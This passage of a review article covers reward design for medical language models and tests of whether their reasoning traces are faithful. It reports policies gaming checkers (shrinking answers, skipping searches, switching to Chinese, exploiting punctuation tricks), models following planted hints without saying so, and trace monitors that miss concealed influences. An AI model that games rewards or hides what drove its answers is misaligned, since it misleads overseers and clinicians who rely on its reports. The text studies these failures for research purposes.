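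Part of the cause was that the system cut the retrieved passages to 256 tokens, which left only a sentence or two of evidence. With a limit of 768 tokens, the share of claims labelled as supported rose from 0% to 35.7%. A far smaller classifier, trained on pairs of clinical sentences, gave varied labels without any such fix.

GPT-4o-mini, the strongest checker, gave plenty of signal. Ji and colleagues then had to close one shortcut after another:

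| Change to the training | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini becomes the checker | Average answer shrinks from 394 to 130 characters |
| Penalty for very short answers | 98% of outputs include no search |
| Small bonus for searching | Searches return, but answers shrink to 141 characters |
| Limits on searches and turns, set by difficulty | 64.4% of answers are in Chinese |
| Instruction to answer in English | Answers are in English and in the right format |

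The formula explains the short answers. If an answer has four supported claims and one contradicted claim, all with full confidence, the checker score is (4 − 1.5) ÷ 5 = 0.5, and the answer score is multiplied by 1.5. If the policy deletes everything except one supported claim, the multiplier rises to 2. The average covers only the claims the policy makes, so leaving out a warning or an alternative diagnosis does not lower the checker score. The switch to Chinese probably worked because the checker's instructions were written for English text.

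Ji and colleagues conclude that a moderate signal trains a better model than a strong one, but their evidence is thin. Their main quality measure was BERTScore, which was a weak guide to errors in radiology reports. The score was 0.600 with the small classifier and 0.591 with GPT-4o-mini, from one training run each, and they accept that this gap could be noise. Meditron, whose labels hardly varied, reached 0.599.

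Most of the improvement over the untrained model's 0.538 may have come from learning the output format. A version with search but no checker scored 0.537, and only 58.6% of its outputs had a properly marked answer. That share was 98.9% with Meditron, whose checks at least forced the policy to produce a readable answer.

A high approval rate is not a reliable warning sign either. The paper reports that the small classifier had a support rate of 85.3% on another policy, Qwen3 4B, close to GPT-4o-mini's 86.1% on the original policy, but the string of shortcuts did not appear. The study does establish that a developer should check the checker's labels on the policy's own outputs, before and during training, as well as its accuracy on a benchmark.

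### Do combined rewards close the gaps?

Mullappilly and colleagues' main remedy was to combine rewards, so that a bad output would have to score well on several at once to get a high total. The final weights were 0.5175 for the judge, 0.3375 for the embedding, 0.10 for format and 0.045 for the image type. The table shows the combined reward for four kinds of answer, all with the right format and image type.

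| Answer | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Correct | 1.00 |
| Placeholder that fools only the judge | 0.66 |
| Hyphen that fools only the embedding | 0.48 |
| Honest but wrong | 0.15 |

When the judge and embedding rewards are combined, a trick such as the hyphen earns less than a correct answer but still much more than an ordinary wrong answer. GRPO will therefore still reinforce the hyphen if none of the sampled answers to a hard question is correct. This fits the training results, in which the combined reward was less erratic but the instability remained.

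The team also added direct rules, such as giving no embedding reward to answers that are very short or mostly punctuation. The full version trained smoothly, but it included several changes at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from combining rewards and how much from the rules.

### Penalties for known shortcuts

Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, used penalties against two shortcuts that the earlier Med-RLVR project had seen on medical multiple-choice questions. In one, the policy states the answer in the reasoning section without giving any reasons. In the other, it puts its reasoning outside that section. Their reward is:

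reward = weight × correctness − weight × answer penalty − weight × format penalty

The format penalty applies when too many words come before the reasoning section. The answer penalty uses an embedding model to compare the reasoning with stock phrases such as "the correct answer is". If the highest similarity exceeds a threshold, that similarity becomes the penalty. Tarek and Beheshti report less reward hacking, better-formatted reasoning and good accuracy.

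These rules take little compute and are easy to inspect, but they check only form. A policy could avoid both penalties by writing a few sentences of irrelevant medical facts. A short, sound argument that ends by naming the answer might also resemble a stock phrase closely enough to incur a penalty.

Each of Ji and colleagues' fixes worked against the shortcut it was designed for, but the model then learned another. The final version, with all the fixes, had a BERTScore of 0.601, almost the same as the small classifier's 0.600 without them.

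### Gating on correctness

Another remedy is to give credit for reasoning only when the answer is right. The Edinburgh imaging experiment did this by multiplying the reasoning score by a correctness score. Because there were only three possible ratings, a program could check correctness exactly.

Ji and colleagues also multiplied, but most of their questions called for free text. Their answer score was about 58% exact match, 25% word overlap and 17% length, and answers of 80 characters or more got full marks for length. A long free-text answer will almost never match the reference exactly. With a word overlap of 0.2, a typical value in their tests, it scores 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.17 = 0.22, about three-quarters of it from length. A wrong answer of the same length with no word overlap would still score 0.17, which a favourable checker could double. The gate therefore hardly measured correctness,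 which may be one reason it did not stop the shortcuts. Halving the weight of the checker's score did not stop them either.

A stronger correctness term helped in a study of science questions, some of them medical. In *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared three rewards on 100,000 open-ended questions. They tested the policies on a set of difficult science questions, in both multiple-choice and open-ended form.

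| Reward | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.5 | 16.3 |
| Model's yes-or-no verdict on correctness | 42.7 | 9.8 |
| Rubric | 48.7 | 18.7 |
| Rubric and heavily weighted final-answer check | 50.8 | 23.6 |

Training on the yes-or-no verdict made the policy worse, which Chen and colleagues attribute to reward hacking. The plain rubric helped a little but encouraged long responses that earned partial credit without solving the problem. Giving the final answer a dominant weight worked best, although a language model still decided whether that answer was right. Perhaps an output that wrongly earns a yes is less likely to also satisfy about 14 separate criteria. This reward assesses the response that follows the private reasoning, so these results don't show what would happen if the judge read the reasoning trace.

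In Kansal and Jha's knowledge-graph experiment, too, adding the path reward to the answer reward helped only when wrong answers carried a penalty. But gating cannot detect a false step that leads to the right answer, so it can supplement a good checker but not replace one.

### Negative credit for false content

Most rubrics treat omissions and errors the same, giving no credit for either. In *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a judge instead scores each criterion +1 if the content is correct, 0 if it is missing and −1 if it is wrong. The reward is the average of these scores, minus a penalty for excessive length.

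Suppose a rubric has ten criteria. A cautious answer gets six right and leaves out four, while a longer answer gets seven right and three wrong. The usual scoring gives them 0.6 and 0.7, so GRPO would favour the longer answer. If each wrong criterion subtracts a point, they score 0.6 and 0.4, and GRPO would favour the cautious answer.

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B on 5,166 questions, using a 32-billion-parameter judge. Three language models proposed criteria for each question, and a fourth kept only those that all three had proposed. Every question also had two general criteria, one for factual correctness.

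| Version | HealthBench's hard questions | Average of six medical tests | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.30 | 45.98 | 87.25 |
| No credit for missing or wrong content | 32.71 | 49.26 | 45.29 |
| Negative credit for wrong content | 36.40 | 51.51 | 44.36 |
| Also compares outputs in tied groups | 38.98 | 51.76 | 74.68 |

Negative credit raised the medical average by 2.25 points. Without it, training rewards were higher (about 0.79 compared with 0.75) but test scores were lower, which Zhu and colleagues see as consistent with reward hacking. The difference in training rewards is weak evidence of this, because replacing some zeros with −1 would lower the average reward even if the outputs were the same.

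The last row of the table addresses groups in which all eight outputs received the same reward, usually a perfect one. GRPO gets no training signal from such groups, and they became more common as the policy improved, reaching 7.7% of groups by the third pass through the data. The judge then used a second prompt to compare pairs of outputs in both orders, and only consistent preferences counted.

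These comparisons affected only 90 of about 15,500 groups, yet the score for following instructions rose by 30 points. Such a large effect from so few groups suggests that results may vary a lot between training runs. Each version was trained only once, so the 2.25-point gain from negative credit is also uncertain.

A more basic limit of negative credit is that all criteria have equal weight, so a serious error may count no more than a trivial one. With 12 criteria, changing one from correct to wrong lowers the reward by 2 ÷ 12 = 0.17, whether the error is a tenfold overdose or a misdescribed symptom. CLR-voyance's weighted criteria can penalize a dangerous mistake more heavily, but a person or model has to choose the weights.

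### Rewards for asking useful questions

A doctor seldom starts with all the facts, so an assistant also has to decide what to ask and when to stop. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, trained MedGemma 4B on simulated cases. In the main task, the model can ask about 18 findings, such as warning signs in a patient with chest pain, before it chooses an action. The outcome reward is:

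reward = value of the action for this patient − 0.03 × number of questions

The dense reward adds credit for each question that reduces uncertainty about how severe the case is. The simulator calculates the reduction from known probabilities, so no judge is involved. Suppose two levels of severity are equally likely, and an answer makes one of them 90% likely. Entropy, a measure of uncertainty, falls from 0.69 to 0.33. With a weight of 0.2, the question adds about 0.07 to the reward, more than the 0.03 deducted for asking it.

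Murphy and Saenz used this extra credit only in training and tested every policy on the original outcome reward. The results below for trained policies are averages of three runs.

| Training | Overall value | Value on high-risk cases | Moderate cases solved well at least once in 12 tries | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 0.160 | 26% | 2.5 |
| Outcome reward | 0.285 | 0.098 | 38% | 1.8 |
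| Dense reward | 0.313 | 0.157 | 67% | 2.1 |

The best possible strategy asks about 3.9 questions. The outcome reward raised the average score, partly by teaching the model to ask fewer questions, but it worsened performance on high-risk cases. The dense reward raised the average score further and roughly preserved the untrained model's performance on high-risk cases, though the model still asked too few questions.

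The test set had only two high-risk cases, so those figures are illustrative at best. The 35 moderate cases are better evidence, and on them the dense reward had a clear advantage, consistent with the accuracy gains from FaithMed's step-by-step rubrics. However, requiring only one success in 12 tries is a lenient standard, since a patient would get only one try.

The right amount of credit depends on the task. In a second simulation, about dosing a blood thinner, the best strategy is to ask roughly three questions. The model asked 1.2 questions on average with a weight of 0.03 and 2.7 with a weight of 0.1. With a weight of 0.2, which had worked for diagnosis, it asked 4.1, and its overall value fell below the untrained model's. Even with a weight of 0.1, its overall value was no higher than the untrained model's.

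In a third simulation, on prescription renewal, the model first learned from good example conversations. Reinforcement learning then raised its overall value from 0.318 to 0.431 with the outcome reward and to 0.415 with the dense reward. On the seven high-risk cases, however, its value fell from 0.195 to 0.032 with the outcome reward and only slightly less, to 0.043, with the dense reward. Both policies had learned to skip questions that mattered for the patients most at risk. The dosing and prescription results come from one training run per setting.

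## How can the faithfulness of reasoning be tested?

Researchers test whether a trace reflects what produced the answer by changing the prompt, the trace or the patient's details and checking how the answer responds. In medical tests from 2026, models often followed a planted hint without mentioning it in their explanations. Such tests can expose an unfaithful trace, but a trace that passes all of them may still be unfaithful.

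### A correct explanation for a borrowed answer

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) includes an exam question about a six-month-old boy with silver hair, light skin, repeated bacterial infections, and white blood cells that contain large pockets of microbes. The correct option, A, is Chediak-Higashi syndrome, an inherited immune disorder. One version of the prompt adds the line "Hint: the correct answer is A."

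Suppose a model doesn't recognise the syndrome, takes answer A from the hint, and then writes, "Silver hair, repeated infections and abnormal white blood cells point to Chediak-Higashi syndrome." This trace is sound, because the findings do point to that syndrome, and grounded, because they all come from the case. But it is unfaithful, because it leaves out the hint that gave the model its answer. A model that did recognise the syndrome could write the same sentence, so a reward based only on the text must score both traces equally.

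Something similar probably happened in the experiment. Claude 4.1 Opus answered 89 of 100 questions correctly without a hint and all 100 with a correct hint, but none of its 100 explanations mentioned the hint. The hint probably supplied about 11 of the answers. This number is uncertain because the model's accuracy on these questions without hints varied by a few points between experiments.

Many researchers still treat reasoning traces as explanations. For *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on models that write out their reasoning. In 14 of the 35 medical papers, a central claim relied on the trace to show how the model reached its answer.

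### Planting a hint

A hint that points to a wrong option makes a clearer test, because the model would seldom choose that option otherwise. The test has four steps:

1. Ask the question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option.
3. Keep the cases where the model switches to that option.
4. Count how many of those explanations mention the hint.

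The approach goes back to Turpin and colleagues in 2023, who used a subtler cue. They ordered the options in the prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position. According to Barez and colleagues' summary, this reduced accuracy by up to 36%, and the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern.

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) extended hint tests to reasoning models. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 did so 59% of the time in a similar test, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Reasoning training seems to help, but DeepSeek-R1's two rates show how much the result depends on the test.

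Afolabi and colleagues' results for Claude 4.1 Opus with wrong hints show how the counting works. The counts below follow from their percentages.

| | Explanation mentions the hint | Explanation doesn't mention it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the hinted option | 41 | 39 | 80 |
| Chose another option | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 51 | 49 | 100 |

The model acknowledged the hint in 41 of the 80 answers that matched it, a disclosure rate of 51%, which leaves 39 suspicious answers. Only 77 answers differed from the model's answer without a hint, so at least three of the 80 matched the hint by coincidence, and step 3 would remove them. Acknowledging the hint didn't help the model resist it. The model followed the hint about 80% of the time whether or not it acknowledged the hint.

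ChatGPT-5 followed the wrong hint on 74 questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 85, and the researchers detected no acknowledgement of the hint from either model. Their detection program may have missed some, because it searched for phrases containing "hint" or "hinted". It would have counted an explanation such as "the prompt gives B as the answer" as not mentioning the hint. The models also had only two to four sentences for their explanations, and the researchers didn't examine their private reasoning. Some of the answers may simply reflect obedience to the user.

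Afolabi and colleagues also repeated the position test, using three example questions whose correct answer was always B. The models wrongly chose B only 1% or 2% of the time. The cue that worked in 2023 had almost no effect on these models, so their reasoning had little influence to disclose, and the test provides little evidence about their faithfulness.

### Traces disclose more than responses

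The largest medical hint test so far appears to be Linzmayer and Elhadad's *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026). They added one misleading sentence to each of 8,627 questions. In one version, the sentence was a fabricated clinical claim supporting a wrong option, and in the other it only asserted that that option was correct. Full reasoning traces are available for two of the models they tested, but users can see only the final response from GPT-5.4.

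| Model | Chose wrong option after fabricated claim | Chose wrong option after bare assertion | Response omits fabricated claim | Response omits bare assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B (distilled) | 63% | 73% | 10% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% | 54% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% | 52% | 87% |

A language model checked for omissions on a subset of 1,153 questions, and its labels agreed closely with a human annotator's (kappa 0.94). The bare assertion misled all three models more often than the fabricated claim did, and their responses mentioned it less often. GPT-5.4 chose the asserted option 71 percentage points more often than usual when the prompt attributed the assertion to an authority, but only 4 points more often when the prompt attributed it to the patient.

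The misleading sentence appeared in the traces much more often than in the responses. The two models with visible traces left it out of only 2% to 19% of traces. A doctor who sees only the response may therefore miss an influence that appears in the trace.

A response that doesn't mention the sentence wasn't necessarily influenced by it. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option in 61% of the responses that didn't mention the bare assertion, but in only 2% of those that didn't mention the fabricated claim. In most of the latter, the model had probably ignored the claim.

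Linzmayer and Elhadad also tested whether another language model could detect answers swayed by a misleading sentence. This monitor received the original question and either the trace or the response, but not the misleading sentence. With a description of typical warning signs, it detected 78% of gpt-oss-120b's misled answers from the traces and 23% from the responses, while flagging 5% of clean ones. The description came from the same data, so the monitor may do worse on new cases.

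The monitor had an easier task than spotting the borrowed Chediak-Higashi answer. Many traces mentioned the misleading sentence, and all the misled answers were wrong, so their arguments probably had weak points. The monitor did worse on traces that didn't mention the sentence. A correct answer with a textbook justification would give the monitor even less to find.

### Does a missing hint prove unfaithfulness?

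*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might draw the model's attention to Chediak-Higashi syndrome, and the model might then choose it because of the patient's silver hair and blood smear. A trace that mentioned only those findings would be incomplete, but the findings would still have contributed to the answer.

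Barez and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which the answer must depend on the steps in the trace and the trace must include every critical cause of the answer. The trace doesn't have to describe every internal computation. They accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but they consider any notable amount of it dangerous.

The disagreement is partly about what readers need. A doctor checking whether a copied error in the notes influenced a diagnosis needs the trace to mention that error. A developer trying to improve the model's reasoning may care more about whether the written steps affect the answer, which a hint test doesn't measure directly.

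### Cutting short or corrupting the trace

Lanham and colleagues tested those effects in 2023 by altering the trace and having the model continue from it to an answer. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), their main methods were cutting the trace short, inserting mistakes and paraphrasing the text.

The corrected-sodium calculation gives a simple example. The correct trace uses a glucose of 527 mg/dL and reaches 137.25. A researcher could change the glucose in the trace to 427, leave the question alone, and let the model finish. If the model relies on the trace, it should answer:

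127 + 0.024 × (427 − 100) = 134.85

An answer of 134.85 would show that the altered line affected the result. If the model still answers 137.25, it didn't use the altered number. It may have settled on the answer earlier, or reread the question and corrected the mistake without saying so. Barez and colleagues count a silent correction as unfaithful because the written steps no longer lead to the answer.

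Linzmayer and Elhadad applied a version of this test to 40 traces in which the smaller DeepSeek model had reached the planted wrong answer without mentioning the misleading sentence. They cut each trace at several points. For each cut, they attached the trace up to that point to the original question, without the misleading sentence, and sampled 30 answers. They estimated the probability of the planted answer as its share of those 30. Because the misleading sentence was no longer in the prompt, any increase over the usual rate had to come from the partial trace.

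The probability typically reached 50% about a third of the way through the trace after fabricated claims (median 0.35), and nearly three-quarters of the way through after bare assertions (median 0.72). These traces influenced the answer but left out what had influenced them, so they would pass a test of whether the reasoning matters and fail a hint test. The later rise after bare assertions may be normal, since a trace often commits to an answer only near the end, and the experiment did not include normal traces for comparison.

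Even when altering the trace changes the answer, the model may not be relying on the trace's content. It may only need some text in the reasoning section. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studied models that can choose not to act, found that altering the trace affected behaviour mainly through the trace's format rather than its content. A good control replaces the trace with filler, which keeps the reasoning section but removes its content.

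Researchers can also examine the model's internal computations. Barez and colleagues describe a study in which Lindsey and colleagues examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model combined a rough estimate with other calculations, but the explanation it gave when asked was the schoolbook method of carrying the one. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) found no clinical study that used such internal tests.

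### Changing a clinical fact

Another test changes the patient's case instead of the trace. Suppose a model recommends metformin for a patient with diabetes, and its trace gives normal kidney function as one reason. Doctors avoid metformin in severe kidney failure, so a researcher changes the kidney result to show severe failure and asks the model again.

| New trace | New answer | Likely explanation |
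|---|---|---|
| Mentions kidney failure | Avoid metformin | The model may have used the result as the trace describes |
| Mentions kidney failure | Give metformin | The stated reason didn't determine the answer |
| Doesn't mention the kidneys | Avoid metformin | The trace leaves out a fact that probably mattered |
| Still reports normal kidneys | Give metformin | The model overlooked the change |

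The first result is encouraging but not conclusive, because a model that chooses an answer first and writes its reasons afterwards can also adapt both to the new fact. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) instead asks clinical models which fact would have to change for a different answer to be right. A researcher could then make that change and check the prediction.

Tests that edit the input need a control, because models sometimes change their answers when only the wording changes. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model's answer changed in 14.9% of them. When they only paraphrased the text, it changed in 14.1%. Without the paraphrase result, the 14.9% would look like evidence that the model relied on gender. They recommend using a control paraphrase that changes about as many words as the edit being tested.

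This affects how to interpret Bolla and colleagues' finding that deleting a concept that a model had cited changed its answer only 23.3% of the time. They also report how often answers stayed the same after a paraphrase, but they don't use that figure as a control. The paraphrase column below is calculated from it.

| Model | Answer changed after deleting a cited concept | Answer changed after a paraphrase |
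|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 16% |
| GLM-4.7 | 28% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B (distilled) | 33% | 14% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13% | 14% |
| MedGemma 27B | 23% | 10% |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 28% | 51% |

For three of the six models, deleting a cited concept had no more effect than rewording the question. This comparison is rough because a language model wrote the paraphrases and reworded the whole question. Still, some concepts may have seemed to matter only by chance, and overlapping clues may have hidden the effect of others.

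Deletions changed 39.8% of wrong answers but only 21.2% of correct ones. Bolla and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models reach many correct answers through shortcuts, but random changes in the models' answers could also explain it. Models are often less certain when they are wrong, so any edit is more likely to change the answer. Consistent with this explanation, deletions also changed answers more often on questions where the models' answers varied between attempts.

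In a similar test, Afolabi and colleagues had the model quote a phrase from the question for each reasoning step, then blacked out that phrase and asked again. About 10% of the deletions changed the answer. The test removed evidence from the question, although *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* describes it as removing steps from the reasoning.

Afolabi and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that deletions helped more often than they harmed. For ChatGPT-5, deletions made 5% of answers wrong on the 92 questions it had got right and corrected 31% on the eight it had got wrong. That is a loss of 92 × 0.05 = 4.6 correct answers and a gain of 8 × 0.31 ≈ 2.5, so removing the evidence slightly lowered accuracy overall.

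### What "faithful" training methods measure

Several training methods promise faithful reasoning but measure something else. Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical-R1*, describe Clinical-Objective Relative Policy Optimization (CRPO), a variant of GRPO developed mainly at Oxford and Imperial College London. Its reward is:

reward = 10 × correct answer + structure score + 0.5 × consistency score

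The structure score is 1 if the output separates its analysis from its conclusion in the required format, plus 0.5 if the conclusion refers back to the analysis. The consistency score is the share of the text that is on task, which discourages, for example, switching languages. The answer accounts for ten of the 12 possible points.

This formula doesn't check how the model reached its answer. A model that copied answer A from the hint and then wrote a well-organised case for Chediak-Higashi syndrome could earn all 12 points, just as a model that worked out the diagnosis could.

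To measure faithfulness, Gu and colleagues had language models count the distinct claims in each trace that were medically correct and relevant to the case. They also counted unsupported or invented claims. The table compares the untrained 3-billion-parameter model with two versions that had first learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces.

| Model | Correct claims, MedQA | Unsupported claims, MedQA | Correct claims, MedXpertQA | Unsupported claims, MedXpertQA |
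|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 6.38 | 0.69 | 6.25 | 0.69 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 11.09 | 0.81 | 12.07 | 0.80 |
| CRPO | 12.95 | 0.76 | 10.66 | 0.79 |

CRPO produced more correct claims than GRPO on MedQA but fewer on MedXpertQA, a harder set of questions. Its accuracy was higher on both, by 2.0 and 3.5 percentage points. The CRPO model made slightly more unsupported claims per answer than the untrained model, but they were a smaller share of its claims. Claim counts also tend to rise with answer length, and Gu and colleagues report that CRPO's answers were longer than GRPO's.

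These are measures of soundness and groundedness. They are useful for a medical model, but the paper does not test whether the trace influenced the answer. The rubrics in FaithMed do not test this either, and Zhang and colleagues call them imperfect proxies for faithful medical reasoning.

Other methods come closer to the causal meaning. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses a second model as a simulator. According to *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a trace earns a reward if it helps the simulator predict the first model's answer when the question changes. In the metformin example, a trace that gives kidney function as the deciding factor should help the simulator predict that a different kidney result will change the answer. If the answer stays the same, the trace has led to a wrong prediction and should earn less.

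*Why2Speak* rewarded the policy directly for depending on its reasoning trace, but faithfulness didn't measurably improve. A likely reason is that the policy could raise this reward by depending on the presence of a trace, whatever it contained. A faithfulness reward can therefore be hacked in much the same way as a judge's score.

### Does rewarding the trace make it less informative?

Rewarding a trace for looking like good clinical reasoning could teach a model to leave out its real reasons. Suppose a model takes the Chediak-Higashi answer from the hint in two sampled outputs. The first trace cites the hint as the source of the answer, while the second gives only the medical findings. A judge of clinical reasoning might score them 0.6 and 0.9. If both answers earn the same outcome reward, GRPO gives the first trace an advantage of −1 and the second +1. The best-match similarity reward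 would neither penalise nor reward citing the hint.

There is some evidence for this concern outside medicine. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reports that rewarding reasoning traces helped when training pressure was low, but too much pressure taught models to hide their intentions while still misbehaving. Chua and Evans also found evidence that reward models make responses less faithful, which may help explain why models without reasoning training disclosed fewer cues.

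Leaving the trace out of the reward doesn't guarantee that the trace stays informative. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) trained models that read images and text. As training progressed, the share of outputs whose trace was correct and matched the answer often declined. Giving credit only when the answer was right and the trace agreed with it helped preserve consistency, but the models then came to rely on shortcuts. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) found that rewards for faithfulness and correctness each improved when used alone but largely cancelled out when added together.

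Rewarding better reasoning in traces could lead to better decisions, because a trace often affects the answer, as the experiment with partial traces showed. FaithMed's accuracy gains from scoring each step fit this view, although they don't show that its traces became more faithful.

Accidents at AI companies provide some reassurance about grading small amounts of reasoning traces. OpenAI found that it had unintentionally rewarded traces while training some of its models, and concluded that this was unlikely to have made them much less informative. Redwood Research's outside assessment, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, largely agreed, and said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident had raised about using the models. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate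 processes* reports that Anthropic made a similar mistake, exposing about 8% of the traces in Claude Mythos's training to the reward function. Medical projects that reward reasoning usually score every trace, so these incidents may say little about them.

The newest general measurements suggest that traces may also become less informative for other reasons. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) measured how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning and how well they can control what their traces contain. Better pretraining improved models' ability to solve problems without written reasoning, and reinforcement learning could increase their control over traces. A model with both abilities has less need to put its real reasoning in the trace and more control over what appears there. The researchers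 call these measures imperfect proxies, but they expect traces to become harder to monitor as models improve.

As of early December 2026, no medical study appears to have directly tested how trace rewards affect faithfulness. A suitable experiment would train three copies of one model, one with an outcome reward, one with a similarity reward and one with a judge reward, and give each copy the same hint tests before and after training. It should also repeat each training run several times. When *Why2Speak* repeated its accuracy-only training with three random seeds, the results differed more between runs than between types of reward.
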